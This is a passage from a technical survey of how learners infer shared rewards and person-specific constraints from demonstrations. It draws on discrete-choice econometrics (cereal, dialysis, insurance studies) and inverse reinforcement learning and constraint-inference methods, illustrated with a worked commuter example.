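A missing option is easier to detect than a cap on average spending if the learner knows who made each trip. In the pooling example, half the commuters have a car and drive on 88 per cent of mornings. Observing each person on two mornings distinguishes this population from one in which everyone has a car and drives on 44 per cent of mornings.

| Share of commuters who | Half have a car | Everyone has a car |
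|---|---|---|
| drive on both mornings | 39% | 19% |
| drive, then take the bus | 5% | 25% |
| take the bus, then drive | 5% | 25% |
| take the bus on both mornings | 51% | 31% |

If a share $\alpha$ of people have a car and drive it each morning with probability $p$, then a share $\alpha p$ drive on a given morning and a share $\alpha p^2$ drive on both mornings. Dividing the second share by the first gives $p$, which is 88 per cent, and $\alpha$ is then one half.

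This calculation works because the learner already knows that the only possible sets are "bus" and "bus and car". *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* proves that a learner without this knowledge can recover both the sets and the choice probabilities within each set if it has at least three choices from every person. The proof arranges the first two choices in a table, with a row for each possible first choice and a column for each second choice. If everyone has the same set, the first choice carries no information about the second, so all the rows are multiples of one another. Each additional set adds an independent row, so the number of independent rows equals the number of sets. The learner can then use the third choice to separate the groups' contributions.

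The theorem has four main premises. Each person's set must stay the same across the recorded choices. Among people with the same set and the same recorded characteristics, choices on different occasions must be independent. People must have some chance of choosing every option in their set. The choice probabilities for one set must not be a mixture of those for other sets. With only three choices per person, this last premise rules out having more sets than options. Commuters choosing among a car, a bus and a bicycle could have any of seven sets, so three mornings of choices are not always enough. Three choices are enough if the sets are nested. For example, a person with a car may be able to reach every restaurant a cyclist can, and a cyclist every restaurant a pedestrian can. In general, the learner needs no restriction on the sets if the number of choices recorded per person is one more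 than twice the number of options, which is seven mornings for the commuters.

The theorem allows tastes to be related to options, and the researchers' data suggest that this matters. They studied three consecutive purchases of breakfast cereal by each of 47,509 American households, and grouped the cereals into five brands. About 40 per cent of households chose among all five, about 15 per cent chose among all but Quaker, and about 16 per cent had only one to choose from. When the researchers assumed that everyone chose among all five, they estimated the weight on price at −16.11. This was far from both of their separate estimates, which were −5.84 for households with all five brands and −56.46 for those with all but Quaker.

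The two groups also bought different things. In the largest market, households that chose among all five brands bought Kellogg 35 per cent of the time. If the others had the same tastes and followed the softmax, removing Quaker would have raised Kellogg's share to 38 per cent. In fact they bought Kellogg 11 per cent of the time and mostly bought smaller brands.

These estimates need a lot of data. In simulations with 2,000 people and five sets, the method found all five sets in 64 per cent of runs in one design and 29 per cent in another, although it found more than four on average. With 50,000 people, it found all five in over 90 per cent of runs in both designs. The researchers estimated the sets separately in 34 markets, which averaged about 1,400 households, so the estimated sets for any one market are uncertain.

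A more basic objection is that people with the same options and characteristics can have lastingly different tastes. Their choices then violate the independence premise, and the method can mistake the difference in taste for a difference in options. The researchers themselves describe the households with one brand as extremely loyal customers. They think that shops usually stocked all five brands, so those households could have bought another but did not want to. Similarly, a car owner who drives on only one morning in 200 may appear to have no car, because the estimator's first step treats any option that people choose less than 1 per cent of the time as missing. The same ambiguity affects clustering algorithms that sort demonstrators by their behaviour.

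The researchers also extend the theorem to cases where each choice depends on the one before, as when commuters form habits. The extension requires at least five choices per person and does not allow for a dislike of driving that lasts throughout the record.

A simpler way to use repeated choices is to treat the options a person has chosen in the past as her set. Crawford and colleagues recommend this, relying on McFadden's result that leaving out options does no harm under the softmax. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, notes that the result generally requires a correction that depends on how the learner selected the options. Suppose commuters with a car drive on 73 per cent of mornings and take the bus on the rest, and the learner builds each person's set from one earlier morning and today. Anyone who made the same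 choice twice has only one option in her set and supplies no information. Among those who made different choices, half went from car to bus and half from bus to car, whatever their tastes. Without the correction, the learner concludes that people like the car and the bus equally.

Guevara proves that the error vanishes as the number of past choices grows, if people's behaviour, their options and the attributes of those options all stay the same. Including older choices adds data, but those choices are more likely to have been made in different circumstances. Attributes such as supermarket prices may plausibly stay the same for a few weeks, but commuters' travel times change from day to day.

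### Variables that change access but not taste

A learner can also use a factor that affects whether people can have an option but not how much they want it. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (2025), Agarwal and Somaini study California patients starting kidney dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood and usually requires three clinic visits a week. Each clinic has limited machines and staff, so it may turn patients away. The records show where each patient went but not which clinics would have accepted her.

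They use two variables. The distance from a patient's home to a clinic affects how much she wants to go there, and the clinic's excess occupancy (how many more patients it has than usual on the day she starts treatment) affects whether it accepts her. They assume that distance doesn't affect whether the clinic accepts her and that excess occupancy doesn't affect how much she wants to go there.

The argument is easiest to follow with one clinic. Let $g$ be the disadvantage of its distance and $z$ its excess occupancy. A patient wants to go there if the clinic's value to her, $u$, exceeds $g$, and the clinic accepts her if $z$ is below some threshold $q$ that depends on the patient. The learner observes only the share of patients treated there:

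$$s(g,z)=\Pr(u>g\ \text{and}\ q>z)$$

Now compare patients at two distances, $g<g'$, and two levels of occupancy, $z<z'$:

$$s(g,z)-s(g',z)-s(g,z')+s(g',z')=\Pr(g<u\le g'\ \text{and}\ z<q\le z')$$

The right side is the share of patients whose value for the clinic lies between $g$ and $g'$ and whose threshold lies between $z$ and $z'$. Repeating the comparison over many small ranges gives the joint distribution of patients' values for the clinic and their thresholds for getting in. This works however the two are related, because $g$ and $z$ change who goes to the clinic without changing patients' values or thresholds.

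Agarwal and Somaini extend this argument to many clinics and prove that, without further assumptions, the learner needs both kinds of variable. Even with complete information about what shifts tastes, it can't recover the distribution of tastes when some people lack options and nothing shifts their access. A clinic's share of patients could then reflect either how many want it or how many it accepts.

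Their data cover about 550 clinics and more than 40,000 patients who started dialysis between 2015 and 2018. When a clinic had one more patient than usual, it went about 1.6 per cent longer before taking its next new patient. Patients also travelled further when the clinics near them were unusually full. In the full model, patients' first-choice clinics accepted them only 59.1 per cent of the time.

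A model that left out rejections made the largest clinics look the most desirable and attributed part of the effect of rejections to tastes. In that model, patients' unexplained tastes for particular clinics had an estimated standard deviation equivalent to 4.8 miles of travel, compared with 4.3 in the full model. Adding occupancy to the reward, as though patients disliked busy clinics, hardly reduced the errors in estimated demand.

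Patients may dislike busy clinics, so occupancy could affect taste as well as access. Agarwal and Somaini reply that they use only short-term departures from a clinic's usual occupancy, and that these have almost no correlation from one year to the next (0.06). A patient who expects to attend for years should therefore care little about how full the clinic is in her first week. This is a good argument for dialysis, but it depends on treatment lasting a long time, so it doesn't apply to a single trip.

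In a car-sharing scheme, other members' bookings might be a suitable variable, since they affect whether a commuter can drive this morning. But if more people book cars when it rains, and she also prefers to drive in the rain, bookings are related to her tastes too, and the learner has to account for the weather. The method is also informative only over the range of access in the data. If she couldn't get a car at any observed level of bookings, the learner can't determine how much she wants one.

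Another approach needs no variable that shifts access. According to Agarwal and Somaini, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl (2021) use asymmetries in people's responses to prices to recover three specific models of how their option sets form. If people consider every option and the reward falls by the same amount for each extra pound, then a £1 rise in the bus fare moves as many people to the car as a £1 rise in the cost of driving moves to the bus. A commuter who takes the bus out of habit and thinks about driving only when the fare rises breaks this symmetry, because she responds to the bus fare but not to the cost of driving.

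This approach requires the right model of how people's option sets form. It also requires a restriction on how prices enter the reward, because if an extra pound lowers the reward more at high prices, responses can be asymmetric even when everyone considers every option. The approach can also miss the limits that matter most here. If half the commuters have no car regardless of price, only the car owners switch, and they switch equally in both directions. The responses remain symmetric, so the learner finds no evidence that anyone lacks a car.

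### Bounds that allow any link between options and tastes

When none of these premises is credible, the learner can report every value that fits the data instead of a single estimate. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes this approach. The researcher first finds which values are compatible with the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range.

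*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* applies this idea to unrecorded options. Its main premise is that everyone has at least $m$ options, where $m$ is known. Sets can otherwise form in any way, including ways that depend on tastes. If there are $N$ options, a person can lack at most $N-m$ of them, so she must choose one of her $N-m+1$ favourites. For example, if everyone has at least two of the car, the bus and the bicycle, nobody chooses her least favourite. The share of people who choose the bicycle therefore can't exceed the share who rank it first or second, and any proposed distribution of tastes that breaks this rule is wrong. The researchers prove that a finite list of such inequalities rules out every distribution of tastes that the data and the premises can rule out.

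They applied the method to car insurance. A household chooses a deductible, the part of any claim that it pays itself, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Earlier studies that assumed households considered every deductible often inferred an implausibly strong aversion to risk. But a household may be unable to afford the premium for a low deductible, or may lack the savings to pay a high one after an accident. When the researchers assumed only that each household chose from at least three deductibles, the data were compatible with low aversion to risk, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. For more than three quarters of households, the researchers could explain the choice only by assuming a restricted set of deductibles.

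This last figure depends on the researchers' model of tastes, which assumes that households maximise expected utility and that their aversion to risk doesn't change with their wealth. A different theory of how people judge risks might explain some of the same choices without any missing options, which is mainly how economists had tried to explain them before. The data are inconsistent with combining the standard model of tastes and full sets of options, but they aren't enough to determine which assumption to give up.

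The premise about the size of the set also matters a great deal. If everyone might have only one option, any choices fit any tastes and the bounds are empty. The researchers therefore offer a weaker version, in which the learner needs to know only the largest possible share of people with a single option. With a bus and a car, suppose that this share is at most one half and that everyone has the same tastes. If people drive on a share $p$ of mornings when they have both options, the observed 56 per cent of bus trips must satisfy

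$$0.56\;\le\;0.5+0.5\,(1-p)$$

This means that $p$ is at most 88 per cent and the value of driving is at most 2. There is no lower bound, because the 44 per cent of trips by car could all come from people who have only a car. The true value is 2, so the bound is correct, but the learner can't tell whether people like driving. If the learner had wrongly assumed that at most 30 per cent of people had a single option, it would have put the value of driving between −1.38 and 0.53, a range that looks more informative but excludes the true value.

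Even recorded options can mislead the learner if they depend on tastes, as with the pet buyers in the first section. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, proves that any pattern of choices can come from consistent people if the options they see depend on what they like. The learner can still find bounds by also using how often each set of options occurs. Suppose it knows that half the commuters have a car and that these owners drive on 88 per cent of mornings. If everyone had a car, commuters would drive on between 44 and 94 per cent of mornings overall. The lower bound counts only the current owners' driving, and the upper bound assumes that everyone who now lacks a car would drive every day. The shared-taste assumption narrows this range to exactly 88 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption even when the learner knows who owns a car.

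Wang also shows how to replace the bounds with an exact answer by comparing several markets where tastes differ but the rule that assigns options is the same. Under this rule, a person's chance of getting a particular set of options may depend on her tastes only through what she would choose from that set. This suits an online shop that shows people products it expects them to buy. It doesn't help in the commuter example, because everyone who has only a bus takes the bus, so the rule would have to give people with different tastes the same chance of having only a bus. That amounts to assuming that car ownership is unrelated to taste.

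### When a personal parameter is unknown

Differences in how much people care about the future can also distort a shared reward, as unrecorded options and budgets can. The previous section showed that when two commuters have the same tastes but different discount factors, this difference can reveal their reward if the learner knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the learner doesn't know them.

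They write down the equations that link the shared reward to each person's policy, as Rolland and colleagues do, but insert discount factors that may be wrong. The equations may then contradict each other, so no reward fits and the learner can detect that something is wrong. Or the equations may have a unique solution, up to a constant, that fits everyone's behaviour perfectly but is not the true reward. Finding exactly one reward that fits is therefore no evidence that the discount factors are correct.

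Adding people makes the second result less likely, because each person adds more equations than unknowns, even when her discount factor is one of them. Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated environments. In one, the agents had to weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two demonstrators there, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward that fitted, and about 40 per cent of these rewards performed badly on new tasks. In all three environments, they also tried every combination of discount factors for three demonstrators, in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination fitted.

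The test used exact policies and demonstrators who shared a reward. When policies are estimated from limited data, the equations usually won't hold exactly even for the true discount factors. The learner then has to accept approximate fits, which can let some wrong discount factors back in. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has this problem, because it matches behaviour only to within a tolerance. In one environment, another of their algorithms ranked the three demonstrators correctly by patience but did not recover their exact discount factors.

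Adding people doesn't solve the problem of unknown caps in the same way. If everyone faces the same prices, the learner can raise the shared reward by $t\,c$ and every person's shadow price by $t$, for any positive $t$, and fit the data exactly as well. This ambiguity is the same with a thousand capped commuters as with two. Different discount factors change the equations in different ways, but the caps all act in the direction of the cost.

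The learner can therefore make progress by finding people for whom that direction differs. Suppose the commuter who uses the car, the bus and the bicycle on 31, 38 and 31 per cent of mornings pays £10 to drive, while another with the same tastes has free parking and pays £6. Both pay £4 for the bus and nothing to cycle. The second commuter also has an unrecorded cap, and uses the three on 59, 26 and 15 per cent of mornings. Relative to the bicycle, the first one's fitted rewards are 0 for the car and 0.2 for the bus, and the second's are 1.4 and 0.6. The true rewards must be the same for both, so

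$$0+10\,\xi_1=1.4+6\,\xi_2,\qquad 0.2+4\,\xi_1=0.6+4\,\xi_2$$

The only solution is $\xi_1=0.2$ and $\xi_2=0.1$, which makes the car worth 2 more than the bicycle and the bus worth 1 more. The learner has recovered the tastes of two capped people without knowing either cap. This required a third option and a ratio of car price to bus price that differed between the commuters. If the second commuter had paid half as much as the first for both the car and the bus, the two equations would again have left one number undetermined.

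The calculation also fails if free parking is related to taste. People who love driving may look for jobs with free parking. The learner would then attribute their extra driving to the lower price and infer the wrong shadow prices for both commuters.

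## Sorting demonstrators into types

A learner with repeated choices from many people can look for groups among them, instead of fitting one reward to everybody or a separate reward to each person. It usually assumes that people belong to a few *latent types*, unrecorded groups whose members share tastes, limits or both. It must simultaneously infer what each type is like and who belongs to it.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gave an early method for sorting demonstrators into types with IRL. Most earlier work on several demonstrators had assumed that they all wanted the same thing and differed only in how reliable they were. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had in mind places like a railway station, where some people buy a ticket and go to a train while others wait to meet a passenger, and a camera records what they do but not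 why they came.

### Guess, assign and refit

Their algorithm uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels. The learner chooses a number of types $K$ and starts with a random reward for each type $k$ and a guess at its share of the population, $\rho_k$. Each reward implies a policy $\pi_k$. The data are trajectories, where trajectory $\xi_i$ is one recorded sequence of states and actions. The learner then calculates the probability that trajectory $i$ came from type $k$:

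$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_j(a\mid s)}$$

The learner then updates the share of each type $k$ to the average of $z_{ik}$ over all trajectories. It re-estimates that type's reward by running ordinary IRL on the whole dataset, weighting trajectory $i$ by $z_{ik}$. It alternates between computing $z_{ik}$ and making these updates until the estimates converge.

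Suppose the learner currently estimates that half of commuters drive on 75 per cent of mornings and the other half on 50 per cent. One commuter drove on 14 of 20 mornings. That record is 4.6 times as likely for the first type as for the second, so the learner gives her an 82 per cent chance of belonging to the first. When it refits the rewards, 82 per cent of her record counts towards the first type and 18 per cent towards the second.

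Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 trajectories through a small grid with puddles. Five came from a simulated agent that avoided the puddles and seven from one that ignored them. The algorithm separated the two types and assigned ambiguous trajectories partly to each. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, which differed in whether the driver hit other cars and minded leaving the road. The learner was then given a short record of new driving in one of these styles, calculated the probability of each type, and acted on the average of the types' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. It did better than both a learner that used only the new record and one that pooled all four styles.

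Researchers still use this approach. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied a version of it to 53 demonstrations by students using a tutoring program. It was better than the alternatives Islam tried at predicting the students' decisions about how to study.

### Equal tastes that look like different types

The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allows types to differ only in their rewards. Suppose every commuter values driving at 2 more than the bus, but half can spend an average of £8.50 a day and the other half only £7. As in the last section, the first group drives on 75 per cent of mornings and the second on 50 per cent. With enough data, the algorithm sorts the commuters into the correct two groups, but it estimates that the first values driving at 1.10 more than the bus and the second values them equally.

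The algorithm treats the caps as tastes, so its description of the types is wrong. It still sorts the demonstrators correctly because the assignment step uses only each type's choice probabilities, which are the same under either description.

The algorithm can also hide real differences in taste. If some commuters value driving at 2 and others at 5, but all have the £8.50 cap, they all drive on 75 per cent of mornings, so the algorithm puts them in one type.

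The error is largest when some people lack an option. If half the commuters have no car, the algorithm creates a type that never drives, and the fit keeps improving as that type's value for driving falls towards minus infinity. Suppose the program stops at −5, and a car-sharing scheme then uses it to decide whether to offer a car to a new member, with no information about that member. The program averages the two types' values for driving, 2 and −5, to get −1.5, so it recommends the bus, although every commuter prefers the car.

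Islam also developed a method that lets the reward change partway through a trajectory, and it improved predictions in one tutoring dataset and three clinical ones. But a change in the constraints on a person could produce the same change in behavior. A student who runs short of time may start skipping exercises she would have liked to do, and a method that allows only rewards to change would infer that her aims had changed.

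### Different tastes under shared limits

A learner can infer some limits as well as tastes if it assumes that the limits are the same for everyone. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* does this with a method named MOCI. Each type has its own weights $w_k$ on known features, and there is one set $C$ of forbidden states. The probability that a person of type $k$ produces trajectory $\xi$ is

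$$P(\xi\mid C,w_k)=\frac{e^{R_{w_k}(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\quad\text{if }\xi\text{ avoids }C,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $R_{w_k}(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and $Z(C,w_k)$ is the sum of $e^{R_{w_k}}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. The learner looks for the limits, weights and shares that maximise the log-likelihood of the data:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\log\sum_k\rho_k\,P(\xi_i\mid C,w_k)$$

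The assignment step and the update of the shares are the same as before. To update the weights, the learner compares the features $\phi(\xi_i)$ of the recorded trajectories with the features that the model predicts, and moves $w_k$ in the direction

$$\sum_i z_{ik}\big(\phi(\xi_i)-\mathbb E[\phi(\xi)\mid C,w_k]\big)$$

MOCI then adds a step to infer the limits. For each state that nobody visited, it calculates how much $\mathcal L$ would rise if that state were forbidden, and it forbids the one with the largest rise. It repeats this until the largest remaining rise per trajectory falls below a threshold.

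Without the threshold, the learner would eventually forbid every state that nobody visited, because forbidding an unvisited state can never make the fit worse. Every recorded trajectory remains possible, and $Z$ can only shrink as other trajectories drop out.

The threshold also determines when the learner treats a disliked tile as forbidden. Suppose there is a single type, and the model predicts that a share $q$ of trajectories will cross a certain tile, but none does. Forbidding the tile then raises the log-likelihood per trajectory by $-\ln(1-q)$. At a threshold of 0.05, the learner forbids any unvisited tile that the model predicted more than 4.9 per cent of trajectories would cross. The paper gives a usual range for the threshold of 0.01 to 2, which corresponds to predicted shares of 1 to 86 per cent. According to the paper, the learner can forbid tiles that people merely disliked if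 the threshold is low, and miss tiles that really are forbidden if it is high.

The main test used a grid of 36 tiles. Two simulated people walked from one corner to the opposite one, and neither could enter the water. One liked grass and the other liked rocks. The learner received ten trajectories from each, shuffled and unlabelled. It correctly inferred that one type liked grass and the other rocks, and it marked the water as forbidden. But it also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that none of the trajectories crossed.

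Such mistakes are likely with only 20 trajectories. If 5 per cent of trajectories cross a tile on average, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 does. Forbidding the tile would then raise the log-likelihood by 0.051 per trajectory, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.05. With 100 trajectories, the chance of missing the tile falls below 1 per cent. In the paper's tests, false limits became less common with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids.

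On a grid of 25 tiles, MOCI's inferred limits had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone is alike. Sorting people into types seems to explain little of this advantage. MOCI's average error on 50 mixed datasets was 0.0267 with a single type and 0.0233 with two.

MOCI cannot find a limit that affects only some people, because it looks for limits only among states that nobody visited. If half the commuters have a car, their trips show that driving is possible, so MOCI can attribute the others' bus rides only to taste. The researchers suggest applying the method to cancer treatment, where eligibility rules apply to everyone but some patients care more about survival and others about quality of life. But the same rules can leave a frail patient with fewer treatments than a strong one, so the learner would need to include each patient's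 health in the state to avoid mistaking frailty for a preference for gentle treatment.

### Different limits under a known reward

The opposite approach is to take the reward as known and let the limits differ. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of cars and trucks, which must keep different distances from the vehicle in front. Their learner is given the reward but not the kind of vehicle that produced each trajectory.

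The learner estimates how often each type takes each action in each state, and assigns every trajectory to the type that makes it most likely. It then infers which actions each type is allowed to take by comparing the recorded trajectories with those of a simulated agent that pursues the known reward within the limits inferred so far. It updates the simulated agents and repeats the process until they behave like the demonstrators. The learner uses whole trajectories because two types may behave identically much of the time. For example, the way a car and a truck drive on an empty road reveals little about the distance each has to keep from other vehicles.

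In four grids of 49 squares, the full method recovered the two or three sets of limits present, while methods that did not sort the trajectories recovered only one. The researchers also used four simulated robots, each with two types of demonstrator whose forbidden regions lay in opposite directions. The table gives the share of test runs in which the learned policy broke each type's limit.

| Robot | Without sorting: type 1, type 2 | With sorting: type 1, type 2 |
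|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Ant | 0%, 67% | 0%, 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%, 100% | 55%, 28% |
| Walker | 100%, 100% | 31%, 25% |

Sorting helped with every robot, though the swimmer and the walker still often broke their limits. In another test, the method recovered after the researchers mislabelled 20 per cent of the trajectories in the first round. They also report promising early results with recorded motorway traffic in which one group of cars kept at least 20 metres from the car in front and another kept at least 40.

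Qiao and colleagues justify the sorting with a theorem that two different policies cannot have the same occupancy measure, so people who divide their time differently must be following different policies. The theorem doesn't show why the policies differ. The method assumes that they differ because people face different limits. None of the experiments tests that assumption, because the researchers built the simulated types to have different limits.

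Suppose the two groups of commuters had no caps and valued driving at 1.10 and 0. A learner that assumed everyone's value was 2 would make the opposite mistake to the one above. It would infer caps that don't exist and wrongly predict that bigger budgets would make people drive more. Motorway data are ambiguous in the same way. A driver may stay 40 metres back because her lorry needs the distance to brake, or because she is cautious.

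### What varied tasks reveal about a shared limit

Limits inferred from one person's behaviour are often too strict, because there are many permitted things she doesn't do. People with different goals do different things, so together they show more of what is allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The learner knows the reward for each task and assumes that the same limit applies to every task.

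Their algorithm is a game between two programs. One searches for the behaviour with the highest reward that the current limit allows. The other changes the limit to penalise this behaviour as much as possible compared with what the demonstrators did. The learned limit therefore tends to forbid high-reward behaviour the demonstrators could have chosen but avoided.

In the main test, a four-legged simulated robot crossed a maze in ten tasks with different starting points and goals. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for it, and the demonstrators rarely did so. The learner inferred false walls when it used only one task, and these would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning ten separate limits and combining them, either by averaging or by taking the strictest, also failed. The learner recovered most of the maze when it fitted one limit to all ten tasks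 together.

Two commuters can show why variety helps. Suppose both have an average budget of £4.62 a day, and the learner knows that cycling is free but not what the car and bus cost. One commuter drives on 31 per cent of mornings, takes the bus on 38 per cent and cycles on 31 per cent. The other has different tastes, and drives on 35 per cent, takes the bus on 28 per cent and cycles on 37 per cent. If both spend their whole budget, the second commuter's 4 extra car trips in every hundred mornings must cost the same as the 10 bus trips they give up. The learner can therefore correctly infer that a car trip costs 2.5 times as much as a bus trip.

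This reasoning works only if the budgets are equal. If the second commuter could spend £5.02 and used the three options on 39, 28 and 33 per cent of mornings, the same reasoning would imply that a car trip costs only 1.25 times as much as a bus trip.

Kim and colleagues give a general condition for recovering the limit in this way, up to its scale. There must be as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are combinations of state and action, and every demonstrator must use up the limit. A grid of 36 squares with five actions would therefore require 180 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and offer a weaker guarantee. If new tasks resemble the observed ones, a learner that has seen enough tasks can keep violations low on average without knowing the limit everywhere. The number of tasks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate limits.

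### Learning what is allowed without learning what people want

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also assumes shared limits, but its learner isn't given any demonstrator's reward. The paper first proves that sometimes no single penalty added to everyone's reward can reproduce the effect of a shared limit, even if the learner is given the rewards. Commuters who value driving at 2 and at 5 would need different penalties under the same £8.50 cap, because the cap's shadow price is higher for the commuter who values driving more. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the cost for each task.

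Lindner and colleagues avoid it by not estimating rewards. If two policies each keep average spending below a cap, any mixture of them does too, so the learner can treat every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe. If it has seen one commuter drive on half of mornings and another on three quarters, and both face the same cap, it can conclude that any frequency in between also keeps within it, but nothing about driving on 80 per cent of mornings. The researchers prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

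The researchers tested the method on grids of 100 squares, with 20 possible goals and 10 squares that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average. Over 100 random grids, the agent kept to the limits, even when the goals changed or the moves became more reliable. They also compared the method with three ways of using ordinary IRL, none of which learned safe policies. One averaged the rewards of all the demonstrators, another learned a shared penalty along with their rewards, and the last learned a shared penalty when given their true rewards.

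In a driving simulator, the learner saw demonstrations of only left and right turns at a junction, then had to drive straight on. It needed about 200 demonstrations to do well. When it could not find a policy within the safe set, it stopped before the junction, which broke no limits but earned no reward. IRL policies usually avoided crashes, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

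Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method can go beyond what the demonstrators did, but only because it is given the rewards and assumes that the true limit belongs to a class chosen in advance. Lindner and colleagues' method is the more cautious choice when such assumptions can't be justified.

Neither method is safe if people's limits differ. A commuter who can spend only £7 a day cannot copy one who drives three mornings out of four, and mixing a car owner's policy with a bus rider's produces a plan the bus rider cannot follow.

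### Shared tastes and different unknown limits

The methods differ in what they hold fixed, and this determines how each one explains a difference in behaviour.

| Source | Rewards | Limits | How it explains differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | unknown, differ by type | not inferred | tastes |
| *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* | unknown, differ by type | unknown, shared | tastes |
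| Qiao and colleagues | known, shared | unknown, differ by type | limits |
| Kim and colleagues | known, differ by task | unknown, shared | tasks |
| Lindner and colleagues | unknown, differ by demonstrator | unknown, shared | tastes, which it does not estimate |

None of these methods covers the commuters' main case, in which everyone has the same unknown reward but different unknown limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 groups of methods for inferring limits, and 14 of them assume a single kind of demonstrator. Three of the other four are the methods of Qiao, Kim and Lindner, and the last is for systems in which several agents act at once. According to the survey, most researchers take the reward as known because different combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same demonstrations.

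*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives the same reason for assuming a known reward, suggesting that learning both the reward and the limits would require a rule for preferring one combination to another. It leaves multiple demonstrators to future work. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) still takes the reward as known in its main setting and learns one limit from all the demonstrations.

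A method for the commuters' case may exist elsewhere. The econometric studies of breakfast cereal and dialysis clinics in the last section come close. They allow for unrecorded options that differ between people, but they model choices of a product or a clinic, not plans in which one decision makes later ones possible.

If commuters have spending caps, the ambiguity described in the last section would also apply to such a method. It could give a lower bound on the shared value of driving, but finding the exact value would require either outside information about a cap or types with different relative prices.

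Sorting would still make the lower bound more reliable, because the bound would no longer depend on the one commuter who happened to drive most often. If the learner assigns the last section's 100 identical commuters, with 20 mornings each, to one type, it can combine their 2,000 mornings into an estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.0 to 1.2. If the learner allows too many types, however, one may consist of the people who happened to drive most, which pushes the bound up again.

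### How many types to allow

Allowing too many types is sometimes harmless. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of types to five in their puddle test, although there were only two kinds of agent. The algorithm found both and produced three copies of them. MOCI also needs the number of types in advance. The researchers warn that too few types force different people into one distorted reward, and too many split similar people into redundant groups.

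They suggest letting the data determine the number of types, using a model that can add types as needed. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, had already developed an IRL method that learns the groups and their rewards together, without a fixed number of groups.

Small datasets may not contain enough evidence to determine the number of types. In MOCI's test, fitting two types instead of one raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory from −203.73 to −203.70. The researchers report that this gain is statistically significant over 50 datasets, but for a single dataset of 20 trajectories the total gain is only about 0.7. The Akaike criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, requires a gain of more than 1 for each extra parameter. A second type adds five parameters (four terrain weights and a share), so the gain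 would have to exceed 5. Applying the rule would therefore lead to one type, although the data came from two.

Short records for each person can also make it impossible to tell which types a population contains. Suppose half the commuters have a car and drive on 88 per cent of mornings, while the rest never drive, and the learner has two mornings from each. The same records would come from a population in which everyone has a car, 38 per cent always drive and the other 62 per cent drive on 9 per cent of mornings. A third morning would distinguish the two populations, because 34 per cent of people drive on all three mornings in the first and 38 per cent in the second. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026), which studies mixtures of such yes-or-no sequences, therefore assumes that each sequence is long compared with the number of types. It also notes that the result of EM depends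 heavily on the starting guess, so a learner should run it from several.

Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting number of types is the number of different behaviours, which can be smaller than the number of kinds of people. Suppose some commuters value driving at 2 and others at 0, and half of each group has a car. Car owners drive on 88 per cent of mornings if they value driving at 2 and on 50 per cent if they value it at 0. People without cars take the bus every day, whatever they would prefer, so the four groups show only three behaviours and are sorted into three types.

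A better fit, even to new mornings from the same people, cannot show whether two types differ in tastes or in limits, because either difference can produce the same pattern of choices. Types could also differ in how randomly their members choose. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) sorts trajectories by combinations of reward and "temperature", the parameter $\lambda$ in the softmax rule. A commuter who values driving at 2 and has no cap would drive on 75 per cent of mornings if her $\lambda$ were 1.82 instead of 1.

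A third option can in principle help distinguish a higher $\lambda$ from a cap, because a higher $\lambda$ shrinks every gap between the fitted rewards by the same factor, whereas a cap lowers each option's reward in proportion to its price. In practice, the difference can be small. For example, suppose a commuter values the car at 2, the bus at 1 and a free bicycle at 0. With $\lambda=2$ and no cap, she uses them on 51, 31 and 19 per cent of mornings. With $\lambda=1$ and a cap that has a shadow price of 0.1 per pound, she uses them on 49, 33 and 18 per cent. If the cap is the true explanation, the learner needs about 2,700 mornings of data before it can expect the evidence to favour the cap by 20 to 1. One commuter would take more than seven years to provide that much data, but a type with 100 members could do so in a month.

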